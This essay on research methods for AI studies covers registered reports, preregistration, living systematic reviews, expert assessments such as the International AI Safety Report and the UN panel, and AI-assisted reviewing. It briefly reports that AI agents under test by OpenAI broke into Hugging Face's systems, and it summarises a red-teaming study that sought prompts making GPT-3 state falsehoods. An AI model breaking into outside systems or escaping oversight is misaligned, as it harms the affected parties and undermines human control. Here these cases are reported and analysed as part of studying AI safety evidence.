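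In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan before the study begins. At the first stage, the researchers submit their introduction, methods and planned analysis. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the study could answer it, and they often ask for changes. If the editor is satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the paper whatever the results.

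The researchers then run the study and submit the complete paper for the second stage. TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines* also call for them to upload their raw data and laboratory log. Reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and drew reasonable conclusions, but they cannot reject the paper for having dull results. The researchers may add unplanned analyses if they label them as exploratory. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

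| Problem | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only the outcomes that worked | Readers can spot it by comparing the plan with the paper | Reviewers make the comparison before publication |
| Writing the hypothesis after seeing the results | Readers can spot it if the plan was specific | The journal has already approved the hypothesis |
| Leaving a disappointing study unpublished | A public plan shows that someone intended to do the study | The journal has promised to publish it |
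| Using a design that cannot answer the question | No check | Reviewers can ask for changes in time |
| Inventing data | No protection | Little protection |

Writing the hypothesis after seeing the results is a problem because the same data cannot both suggest a hypothesis and test it. A team might expect a chatbot to flatter people more in long conversations, find no such effect, but notice that it flatters people more when they ask about money. That pattern could be real or due to chance. If the paper presents it as the original prediction, readers will wrongly think the study tested it.

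### Evidence from psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers, as Binney and colleagues report.

Researchers' skill at choosing true hypotheses is unlikely to explain the 96%. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, studies with 80% power would have confirmed only about 80% of them. Unless the studies had far more power than is usual in psychology, researchers probably left some negative results unpublished or reworked them into positive ones.

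The lower figure is also unlikely to come from small samples, because journals often require more statistical power for registered reports. *Cortex* requires 90% power at a 2% significance level. If every registered report had met that standard, a success rate of 44% would mean that a little under half of the hypotheses were true.

However, nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random, so the format may not explain the whole 52-percentage-point difference. Researchers who expect a null result have a good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication. Many registered reports also repeat earlier studies, often because someone doubts the original finding. The two formats can also attract different kinds of research. Binney and colleagues found that only one of 62 registered reports in *Cortex* included patients with conditions affecting the brain, compared with nearly half of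 the 145 ordinary papers they checked.

Soderberg and colleagues (2021) found that researchers judged registered reports to be of higher quality than ordinary papers, but careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format. The comparison does not show how often the findings were true, and it did not involve AI safety research.

A randomised trial could separate the effect of early review from differences between researchers who seek it and those who don't. Clark, Drax and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Registered Reports Funding Partnerships*, interviewed 32 people about schemes in which a funder and a journal coordinate their reviews of a proposed study. They concluded that a trial was feasible in principle, but that the schemes were receiving too few submissions. Only one author had reached publication.

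### Researcher degrees of freedom in AI experiments

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that researchers who experiment on AI models have even more freedom than those who study people. They choose the model and its version, the wording of the prompt, and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. They also decide how long the model may work on an answer, whether to retry after a refusal, and how to turn a written reply into a score. Running another combination may take seconds and cost a few cents, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit and pay more participants. Researchers can report results from GPT-4 without mentioning that they also tried Claude and Gemini.

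To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a recently seen number. Psychologists measure it with an index. If people who first see the number 200 give an average estimate of 140, and people who first see 100 give an average of 100, the index is (140 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100), or 0.4. Studies of people typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6.

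She used nine models from three families and five estimation questions. She also tested three versions of the instructions, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, and three ways of presenting the anchor in the prompt. She analysed the data with and without outliers, which makes 9 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2, or 2,430 combinations. The index ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, a stronger effect than people usually show. A researcher could pick three models from different families, report human-like anchoring in all of them, and appear to have a robust finding.

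Some of this variation may come from real differences in how prone models are to anchoring and how much questions invite it, rather than from arbitrary choices. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. She also did not measure how often researchers pick favourable combinations. But someone who reads about only one combination cannot tell whether the other 2,429 would have given a similar answer.

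### A preregistration form for AI studies

Vaccaro proposes a form that covers these choices. Researchers give the model's exact identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of GPT-4, along with its settings and the full text of every prompt. They state how they will handle refusals, failed replies and retries. If another model will grade the answers, they also specify its version and instructions. A team that wants to show its result holds for several models must list all of them in advance and report the results for each.

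The form also has questions about pilot tests, covering how many prompts the team tried, which models it used, and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts to find one that the models understand is fine. But if the team chose a prompt because it produced the expected effect, the main study partly repeats a result the team had already seen, and readers should treat the study with more caution.

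Horton and colleagues, who use language models to simulate people in economic experiments, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it lets researchers try many versions until one works. Sharing the code does not solve this, because others can repeat the published version but cannot see the ones the team discarded.

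She argues convincingly that registration is needed, but a team could still run the whole experiment, register the version that worked, and then run it again. Researchers confirm on the form that they have not started collecting data, and a false statement could damage their reputation. Still, outsiders would have trouble discovering a private test that took an afternoon.

### PREP-Eval

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for planning, registering and reporting tests of AI systems. It is intended mainly for small and medium-sized teams without an established testing process. The protocol has six phases, and the team registers its plan at the end of the third.

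One of their examples is a 2023 study in which Casper and colleagues red-teamed GPT-3, meaning they tried to make it misbehave. They looked for prompts that would lead it to make obviously false statements.

| Phase | What a team does | The GPT-3 example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | Says why it is running the test and what would count as success | Find varied prompts that raise the share of false statements from about 30% to above 70% |
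| 2. Evaluation design | Compares possible methods, chooses one and specifies the analysis | Train a program to write such prompts, then have people check GPT-3's replies |
| 3. Project plan | Sets a timetable and registers the plan | About six months, with no public registration |
| 4. Data collection | Runs pilots, then the full test, and cleans the data | People label 20,000 statements as true, false or neither, and the labels are used to train the program |
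| 5. Data analysis | Carries out the planned analysis and measures uncertainty | GPT-3 makes false statements in 74% of its replies to the new prompts and 30% of its replies to ordinary ones |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Reports the results and explains any changes to the plan | The team reaches the target, but the prompts cover few topics |

Carro and colleagues applied the protocol to this study after it was published. Four of their other examples were also done after the fact and the last is hypothetical, so none of the examples shows whether PREP-Eval improves a test when a team uses it from the start.

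Because the GPT-3 study had no dated plan, readers cannot tell whether Casper's team chose the 70% target before or after seeing the 74% result. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 74% runs from about 65% to 83%, so the true rate could be below the target. A registered plan could have specified whether the estimate or the whole interval had to exceed 70%. It could also have defined "varied". The program mostly wrote prompts about American politicians and Russia, and the team had set no measure of variety by which this would count as a failure.

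Registration would not have protected the team from a bad measure. In one version of the experiment, ChatGPT rather than people labelled the statements. The resulting prompts appeared to succeed 76% of the time, but the replies showed no particular tendency to be false, and many were toxic or nonsensical. Under a plan that relied only on the automatic score, this would have counted as a success.

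Carro and colleagues advise against using the protocol for tests with very short deadlines, purely exploratory work, or routine tests with standard methods. It is also less suited to studies of how people perform with AI, such as METR's trials. It is most useful when someone else will rely on the result, for example in an audit. A registered list of planned tests would also let readers check whether a developer's system card had left any out.

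Registration can be private, which makes sense when a plan describes dangerous prompts. But a developer that registers privately and never releases the plan gives outsiders no more protection than one that doesn't register. A regulator or another trusted body could hold the plan and later confirm that the developer reported every test in it.

### Earlier attempts in machine learning

NeurIPS hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. Researchers submitted proposals without results, and if reviewers accepted a proposal, the researchers then ran the experiments. The idea did not spread to the main conferences.

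Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, checked the websites of the 20 top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. Despite his title, he could not make a case against using the format for research that tests a hypothesis, though he did find reasons why it suited the field badly. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, most of which have one deadline and one round of review. A conference that approved plans in one round and results in the next would have to decide what to do with teams that did not finish in time. Researchers with a new idea also fear that someone else will publish it while they wait for approval.

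*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-part preregistration form meant to fit the way people already build machine learning models. Researchers usually train a model on one set of data, adjust it on a second, and measure its accuracy on a third, the test set, which they should use only once. They complete the first part of the form before training, defining the problem and the measure of success. They complete the second part just before they open the test set, registering the finished model and listing any changes to the original plan.

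The team uses an example from social media to show why the problem needs defining early. A program that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be nearly 100% accurate, because so few posts reach ten shares that "no" is almost always right. A program that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A safety researcher could make the same mistake with rare harms. If 1% of conversations are dangerous, a detector that calls every conversation safe is 99% accurate but finds none of the dangerous ones.

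Hofman and colleagues then watched six doctoral students use the form when predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. During training, one student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, three students described steps that would reuse the test set. If they did not report this, their accuracy figures would be too optimistic. Six people are too few to show how common such reuse is, but all six did machine learning research and had just gone through a procedure meant to prevent it.

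### How long the first stage takes

Writing a plan takes less time than having it reviewed. In Carro and colleagues' hypothetical example, an organisation compares two face recognition systems over 18 weeks. The team spends one week writing the plan and two weeks collecting comments from experts and other interested groups, then starts gathering data in week four. It would have had to do some of this work later anyway. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration partly to speed up its testing.

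First-stage review at a journal is slower because it often takes several rounds. Cardiff University's *Registered Reports Community Feedback* includes answers from 36 authors who used Peer Community In Registered Reports, a non-profit reviewing platform. Five had one round of first-stage review, sixteen had two, seven had three, five had four, and two had seven or eight. The authors rated the speed of first-stage review at 4.6 out of 5 on average, but people who were happy with the process may have been more likely to respond, and some respondents had worked for the platform.

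If reviewers took four weeks per round and authors spent three weeks revising between rounds, two rounds of review would take 11 weeks. Anthropic released new versions of Claude Opus about every two months in 2026, so a version named in the original plan could have a successor before the test began.

Other requirements can add to the delay. De Gruyter Brill's *Registered Reports Guidelines* ask authors to confirm at submission that they have funding and ethics approval. If reviewers then change the design, the team may have to go back to the ethics committee. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association says its journals typically suggest a year after acceptance for carrying out the study. That is reasonable for research on speech therapy but far too long for a test of one chatbot version.

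Researchers later recover some of the time spent on the first stage. Reviewers of an ordinary paper may find a flaw that the authors can fix only by repeating the experiment, and a rejected paper has to start again at another journal. Registered reports are very rarely rejected at the second stage.

### Faster forms of review

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the journal *Royal Society Open Science* recruited volunteers who agreed to review registered reports on the disease within 24 to 48 hours. Reviewers can evidently work that fast in an emergency, but they may not keep doing so for every new chatbot over many years.

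Peer Community In Registered Reports offers scheduled review, which is not limited to emergencies. Authors first submit a short outline, and while they write the full plan, the platform finds reviewers who set aside time to review it. This shortens the wait for reviewers, but authors still need time to revise the plan.

The platform also accepts some studies that have already begun, provided the researchers disclose how much of the data they have seen. A team could therefore start collecting a model's replies before its developer withdraws it, while reviewers assess the analysis plan. The reviewers would have little chance to improve the prompts, but they could still judge the study without knowing its results.

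F1000Research's *Registered Reports* advertises publication in as few as 14 days. The publisher achieves this by posting articles before inviting reviews, so experts may not have approved a plan within that time.

*From COVID Crisis to ChatGPT*, an account by researchers at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, describes how slow review discourages careful planning. During the pandemic, officials needed to know within a week whether to close schools, but a traditional systematic review took 12 to 24 months. The team began using machine learning to speed up its reviews, and later wanted to know whether ChatGPT could judge the risk of bias in medical trials, which is slow and normally takes two trained people.

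The team planned to select 100 trials at random from reviews published by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous health reviews. It would use 25 to develop a prompt and the other 75 to compare ChatGPT's judgements with those of human reviewers. Keeping the two sets apart prevents the team from adjusting the prompt to fit the trials used in the comparison. The team also specified in advance that it would use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If ChatGPT and the reviewers agreed on 80% of the trials but would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa would be (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.5.

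The researchers posted their protocol as a preprint and sent it to a journal, which published it after peer review. Meanwhile, other teams published studies of the same question, mostly without advance plans. Some found excellent agreement and others found the opposite. The Norwegian team suspects that some of these teams changed their methods after seeing the data, though differences in their aims could also explain the conflicting results.

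Publishing a protocol doesn't guarantee that the results will be published, so the team had accepted much of the delay of a registered report without its main benefit. The team has called for more journals to offer registered reports, with fast review of plans and rapid publication of results.

### Registering a rule for choosing the model

Slow review does less damage if researchers register a rule for choosing the model instead of naming one. Suppose a team wants to know whether ChatGPT is less likely to recommend emergency care when people describe an emergency vaguely. Doctors write 300 scenarios, each with a precise and a vague description, and the team submits every description to the model once. If vague wording makes the advice worse in 12% of scenarios and better in 5%, about 270 scenarios are enough for 80% power.

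The plan names the product but not the version:

| Decision | Registered rule |
|---|---|
| Model | The one ChatGPT gives free users by default on the selection date |
| Selection date | The first Monday after in-principle acceptance |
| Length of the test | All 600 prompts within 48 hours |
| Default model changes during the test | Start again on the new model and report both sets of results |
| Test is too easy | If the model is right in over 90% of 50 separate pilot scenarios, use a harder set that the reviewers have already approved |
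| Model asks a follow-up question | Give the answer written in advance for that scenario |
| Model refuses to answer | Do not retry, and count it as a failure unless the reply recommends emergency care |
| Scoring | Two doctors score each reply without seeing the user's description, and a third settles disagreements |
| Conclusion | Name the model version and test dates, and make no claim about AI in general |

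Vaccaro's form allows rules like the one about difficulty if researchers set them in advance. That rule is useful here because nobody can know how good the next model will be. The rule about follow-up questions matters for a similar reason. OpenAI says newer ChatGPT models ask more of them, and a plan written for an older model might not include a way to score a reply that asks one.

The main benefit of the rule is that the model does not get older during first-stage review. Suppose that stage takes 11 weeks, testing and scoring three, writing three, and the second stage six. At publication, the choice of model will be 23 weeks old if the team names the model when it submits the plan, but 12 weeks old if it uses the rule. In an ordinary paper, the choice would be about 32 weeks old, assuming the same six weeks for testing and writing, followed by the median 180 days from submission to publication.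 With the six-week half-life that Vercel found among software teams, a model would keep 25% of its initial use after 12 weeks, 7% after 23, and 2.5% after 32. The times for the registered report are guesses, but a slower first stage would not change the 12 weeks. The team could also post a preprint six weeks after choosing the model.

The rule also makes secret testing harder. If OpenAI releases a new default model after the team submits its plan, the team cannot have tried the experiment on that model before submitting. The team could still delay its revisions until OpenAI released a model it expected to do badly, so the editor should set a deadline for revisions. The team should also keep its scenarios private until the test is over.

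## Living systematic reviews

A registered report can give a trustworthy answer about one model, but a hospital deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot would rather know what all the trials found, including conflicting results. A systematic review gathers those findings, but it starts to go out of date as soon as the team runs its last search. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 medical reviews and found that 23% needed updating within two years, including 7% that were already out of date when published.

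In a living systematic review, the team searches again on a stated schedule and adds new studies as they appear.

### The review cycle

Suppose a team wants to know whether chatbots help people decide where to seek medical care. The team first publishes a protocol that sets the question, the kinds of study to include and how to combine them. An ordinary review's protocol does this too, but a living review's protocol also sets how often the team will search for new studies, when it will publish a new version and when it will stop updating the review.

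The team then runs the same search every month or so. Two people screen the titles and abstracts, read the promising papers in full, and settle any disagreements. They extract each study's results, number of participants and, for AI, the exact model version and test dates. They also assess the risk of bias, for example by checking whether many participants dropped out or whether the researchers changed the main outcome.

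If the studies are similar enough, the team pools their results into an average that gives more precise studies more weight. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the standard error, which measures how much a result would vary by chance. A trial with a standard error of 2 percentage points counts four times as much as one with a standard error of 4.

Most new studies don't justify rewriting the whole review. The team might publish a new version only when the average result across studies crosses a threshold that matters for decisions, or when the team's confidence in that average changes. Otherwise, it might post a dated note on what the latest search found. Repeating the analysis with each update makes false positives more likely, as repeated analyses do during a trial. Every version needs a number, a search date and a list of changes, and earlier versions should stay online.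 The team retires the review when the answer is settled, the question no longer matters or new studies stop appearing.

### When a review should be living

Living systematic reviews take a lot of work. *Living systematic review: 1. Introduction* (Elliott, Synnot and colleagues, 2017) recommends them only if the question is a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence leaves important uncertainty, and new studies are likely to change the conclusion.

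Chatbot health advice meets all three conditions. AI psychosis meets the first two, but it still has few comparable studies. A team could search for new ones every few months and start a full review once there are enough to combine.

COVID-19 showed how useful the method can be, because doctors could follow a single source as the evidence grew. In May 2020, Cochrane reviewers published a review of treatment with blood plasma from people who had recovered. They had only eight uncontrolled studies covering 32 patients and could not tell whether the treatment worked. By 2023, the same review included 33 randomised trials with almost 25,000 participants, and the reviewers concluded with high certainty that plasma did not reduce deaths among people with moderate or severe disease.

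Many other living reviews were updated less often. Akl, El Khoury and colleagues (2023), in *The life and death of living systematic reviews*, found 76 of them in a search up to April 2021, nearly two thirds on COVID-19. The median review had two versions, and at least a quarter had only one, though some were too new to need an update. Of the 19 that had stated a schedule and published at least one update, eight had since gone more than three times the planned interval without another. None of the 76 had announced its retirement, so when updates stopped, readers could not tell whether the team had found nothing new or had given up.

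Journals and universities reward a new paper more than a fifth update to an old one. *Living systematic reviews ensure evidence stays current* proposes extending registered reports to living reviews and setting up a hub for them in each field. A journal could, for instance, approve the protocol once and promise to publish each update even if the conclusion stayed the same. A hub could keep searching for new studies after the original authors moved on.

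### Pooling results from different models

The plasma reviewers could combine trials from 2020 and 2022 because the treatment stayed broadly the same. But chatbot trials test different models, so their average result may not describe any model that people can use.

The numbers below are invented. They represent ten trials of five models that one developer released six months apart. Each trial measures how many more people choose the right kind of care with the chatbot than without it, and a minus sign means that people did worse with the chatbot.

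| Model's release | Gain in one trial (percentage points) | Gain in another trial (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Month 6 | −1 | 3 |
| Month 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Month 18 | 5 | 9 |
| Month 24 | 8 | 12 |

If every trial has a standard error of 2 points, which takes about 1,250 people per arm, the pooled gain is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 5.2. The interval is narrow, but it fits only the model from month 12, and the two trials of the newest model averaged a gain of 10 points.

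Reviewers normally use a random-effects model when they expect true effects to differ between studies. Here it would widen the interval to about 0.9 to 7.1, which still excludes 10. They could also calculate a prediction interval, the range in which a further model's result should fall. It would run from about −7 to 15, too wide to help a hospital decide.

A better approach is meta-regression, which fits a line through the results. In this case the line relates each trial's gain to the month in which the developer released the model:

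gain = a + b × month

Because the trials are equally precise, the team can use the ordinary slope formula. For each trial, they multiply the month's distance from the average month (12) by the gain's distance from the average gain (4). These products add up to 360 and the squared month distances add up to 720, so the slope b is 360 ÷ 720, or 0.5 points a month. The line passes through the two averages, so a is 4 − 0.5 × 12, or −2.

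For the newest model, the line gives a gain of 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7.9 to 12.1. For a model released at month 30, it predicts 13 points. This assumes that progress continues at the same rate, but a developer can easily break the trend by changing how it trains a model.

The *Cochrane Handbook*, the standard guide to systematic reviews, advises having at least ten studies for each characteristic in a meta-regression. With only three trials, a team that estimated the scatter from its own data would need an interval of 12.7 standard errors on each side of the slope, instead of about two. The trials must also cover models of different ages, because ten trials of GPT-4o alone could not show a trend.

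Poor reporting makes it harder to find ten trials whose models can be dated. If only half of the trials identify the model version, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues found in their audit, a team with 12 trials could date the models in about six.

Even with enough trials, an apparent effect of release date may come from other differences between the trials. Later trials may use harder scenarios or more experienced participants, or compare the chatbot with a search engine that now gives AI-written answers. A team with too few trials should list the results by version without pooling them. It should pay most attention to studies that tested two versions under the same conditions, as the UK AI Security Institute's persuasion experiments did with GPT-4o.

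### Weak studies of technology and young people

Pooling studies cannot correct a flaw that they all share. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) appraised recent reviews of how digital technology affects young people's mental health, and warned that research on AI could repeat the mistakes of research on social media. Reviews of social media research inherited problems from the studies they combined. Researchers often treated social media as a single cause, although messaging a friend and scrolling through strangers' videos are different activities. Their measures quickly became outdated, and their samples often left out the most vulnerable young people.

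Many of the studies also asked people how much time they spent online, which people estimate poorly. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled comparisons of self-reported and logged media use and found a correlation of only 0.38. If the errors were random and the true correlation between use and well-being were −0.20, a study based on self-reports would find about −0.20 × 0.38, or −0.08. Pooling fifty such studies would give a very precise estimate, but it would still be about −0.08. The errors may not be random either, since unhappy people might overestimate their use, which would make the negative correlation look stronger.

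A living review would update this misleading estimate every few months. Mansfield and colleagues want researchers to agree early on which uses of AI and which outcomes matter most, and to choose study designs that can identify causes. Conversation records are the chatbot equivalent of logged screen time, and they also show what people used the chatbot for.

### A living map of language models in health care

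The EPPI Centre, a research group at University College London, maintains a living map of studies on language models in health and social care, with funding from the UK's health department. A map sorts studies by features such as topic, task and model, without judging their quality or combining their results. A hospital could use it to find studies that tested chatbots for stroke patients, but not to learn whether the chatbots were safe.

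The eleventh version, published on 30 June 2026, contains 996 fully classified reports (EPPI Centre, 2026). A separate part holds another 2,104, about two thirds of the total, with only basic labels. Most of these concern medical training, exam questions and general questions from patients. The team gave them less attention because many were small and similar, and because it judged clinical uses more important to decision-makers.

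To find new studies, the team uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of about 250 million research records. A program scores each new record by how likely it is to belong in the map, and the team imports the top 500 from each monthly update, along with the results of other searches. Another program discards the least promising records, and a researcher screens the rest. At first, four researchers independently judged the same 94 records and reached an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. After they reached 0.97 on a further sample, the team let one person screen each record.

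The team has published a new version of the map about every two months since October 2024, but each version appeared 46 to 147 days after its search date (median 91). The team has also excluded preprints since August 2024. If peer review takes the median 180 days that Gringras and Salahshoor reported, a study would typically reach the map about nine months after submission to a journal. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would have released about 14 flagship models in that time.

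The map also puts everything from GPT-2 to ChatGPT into one category for OpenAI's models, so a team that wanted to run a meta-regression on release dates would have to go back to the papers.

Living work on harms is less developed. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) began *The AI Risk Repository* at MIT with 777 risks taken from 43 published frameworks, and have added more since. It is a useful checklist for anyone planning a safety study. However, it catalogues risks that people have described, so the number of entries on a risk shows how much attention it has received but is weak evidence of how often the harm occurs.

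### The International AI Safety Report

Governments often rely on expert assessments, in which specialists read widely and agree on a summary. One such assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

Publishing the International AI Safety Report once a year soon proved too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), the report's chair and two lead writers write that models trained to reason step by step were a recent development in January 2025, and that millions of people were using them daily by October. The team therefore began publishing shorter Key Updates. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October, covered new capabilities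 and their implications for risk. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

The second full report appeared in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025. This gap of two to three months is good for a document of this size, and about the same as the EPPI Centre's. Outside specialists read early drafts. A panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then commented on a full draft.

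The contents still went out of date quickly. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that the best models' score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 10% to 25% that year. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

The February report also said that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The report defines loss of control as having no clear path to regaining it, and people did stop the agents, so the break-in does not strictly contradict the report. But a minister who read only the report in August would have missed the most relevant incident so far.

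The writers did not commit to a published search that others could repeat, or to the same bias checks for every study, so a disputed result can get through. The *First Key Update* cites a finding that reasoning models fail on problems above a certain complexity, which closely matches the Apple puzzle study of June 2025. The passage does not mention that some of the Apple puzzles had no solution. Someone filling in a bias form for that study would have had to look for such flaws.

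The 2026 report also narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 report covered. Bengio and colleagues say this lets them go deeper where uncertainty is greatest and avoids duplicating the United Nations panel's work. However, readers cannot follow the omitted topics from one edition to the next, as they could in a living review with a fixed question.

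### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and may not recommend policies. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July, days before a meeting of governments in Geneva, and plans to publish its next annual report in time for another meeting in May 2027.

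The panel describes the text as a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as how AI will affect employment and whether existing rules for AI work. Such a list helps funders decide which studies to pay for.

Between annual reports, the panel issues thematic briefs. In July it named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among its likely topics, but its first brief, in September, examined the Hugging Face break-in, using both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and earlier research. According to the page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, updated versions will appear there and earlier ones will stay listed, much as in a living review. A brief on how countries can build their ability to use AI followed in November, according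 to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

| | Living systematic review | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Narrow and set in advance | Broad, but limited to frontier risks since 2026 | Broad, across seven domains |
| Choice of evidence | Published search and inclusion rules | Writers' judgement, with outside review | Members' judgement |
| Assessment of studies | Same bias checks for each study | Writers' and reviewers' judgement | Members' judgement |
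| Disagreement | Shows each study's result | Should state where and why experts disagree | Broad consensus |
| Updates | On a stated schedule | Yearly, with Key Updates in 2025 | Yearly, with briefs as issues arise |

The Safety Report's commitment on disagreement comes from its published principles, summarised on the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* page.

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the UN panel a week after its first report. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked the panel to publish how it assesses evidence, chooses priorities and handles minority views. They pointed out that the panel warns about developers testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The panel's report names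 its donors, three governments and a private fund, but does not say how much they gave or disclose the members' interests.

They also asked whether governments could alter the findings, as they can when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approves its climate summaries line by line. The AI panel's September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, answers that question by stating that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The request for a published method remains unmet, so readers who disagree with the panel's report cannot look up which studies it excluded and why, as they could with a systematic review.

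Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a related complaint about the panel's first brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why the panel had chosen this break-in, and argued that it treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. The criticism is a little one-sided, since the panel, in its press release, called neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the break-in. Still, a published rule for choosing topics would have made the choice easier to defend.

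Policymakers should also be careful about treating the two assessments as independent confirmation of each other. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, at least two other panel members are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel cites the Safety Report as evidence.

Expert assessments have an advantage when there are few studies. In September 2026, a systematic review of AI agents escaping human control would have had very little to include, while the panel could combine an investigation, company records and laboratory results within about two months of the incident. A living review is more reliable for questions that many teams have studied in similar ways, such as whether people make better medical decisions with a chatbot, because others can check each step.

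### AI tools that speed up reviewing

AI can do some of the work that makes living reviews hard to sustain. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested otto-SR, a system they built with OpenAI models. During screening, it kept 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers, and was about as good as they were at rejecting ineligible ones. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people. The team then used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which they estimate would normally take about 12 person-years.

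Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, a systematic review of 19 studies. The median error rates were:

| Task | Median error rate |
|---|---|
| Searching for studies | missed 91% of them |
| Screening | wrongly excluded 28% |
| Extracting data | 14% wrong |
| Assessing risk of bias | 27% wrong |

Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 50 are eligible. A tool as accurate as otto-SR would miss about two of the 50, the human pairs would miss about nine, and a tool with the median error rate in the other review would miss about 14.

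The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The 19 studies tested older models than otto-SR uses, often with simple prompts, so their median has the same weakness as any average across versions. The otto-SR figures come from the system's developers, and the models may have seen some of the published Cochrane reviews during training. A living review team can measure how well a model screens records on its own topic by having people screen a random sample and comparing their decisions with the model's.

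The EPPI Centre's map is an example of a gradual switch. By its third version, the map had a backlog of 1,036 reports. For the fourth, the team paused screening of new records and set up a system in which GPT-4o helps to classify reports. The team added 605 reports to the fourth version, compared with 95 to the third, and by June 2026 the backlog had fallen to 96. People still decide which studies belong in the map, and they classify systematic reviews themselves.

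The team also stopped recording the type of health service in each study and removed 67 commentaries and similar articles, because the AI tools could not classify either reliably. In the same way, reviewers could easily keep the questions that AI answers well and drop the ones that matter most to patients, without noticing.

Model changes can also affect the AI tools used to produce a review. The EPPI Centre still listed GPT-4o as its classification tool in June 2026, four months after OpenAI had removed that model from ChatGPT. When OpenAI also withdraws it from outside developers, the team will need a replacement, which may classify the same paper differently. Switching models could then make the research appear to have changed when it had not. Running both models on a few hundred old papers before switching would show how their classifications differ.

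The UN panel's July report, citing a 2024 paper, states that AI-assisted screening can reduce the workload by roughly 60% in some research settings. For a small team, that could determine whether it publishes a fifth update. Assessing bias should be the last task handed to AI, because it takes the most judgement and a mistake can change how much readers trust the whole result.

### Fabricated papers

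Tools that speed up reviews can also bring in bad studies more quickly. Reynolds, Christie and colleagues (2025) warn in *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?* that AI-generated fake papers could overwhelm the usual way of reviewing evidence. Screening does not protect against them, because a fake paper can meet every inclusion rule.

A suspect trial misled reviewers before chatbots could write trial reports. In November 2020, researchers in Egypt posted a preprint reporting that ivermectin, an anti-parasite drug, greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19. The repository withdrew it in July 2021 after a student, Jack Lawrence, found copied text and others found apparently duplicated patient records. By then several reviews had included the trial. One, by Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool and his colleagues, had reported 56% fewer deaths with ivermectin. They later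 repeated their analysis without the suspect trials and those at high risk of bias, and found no significant effect on survival.

The MIT materials study could have done similar damage. A living review of AI and scientific productivity that added it in January 2025 would have reported a large effect, apparently from a randomised experiment, until MIT disowned the paper in May.

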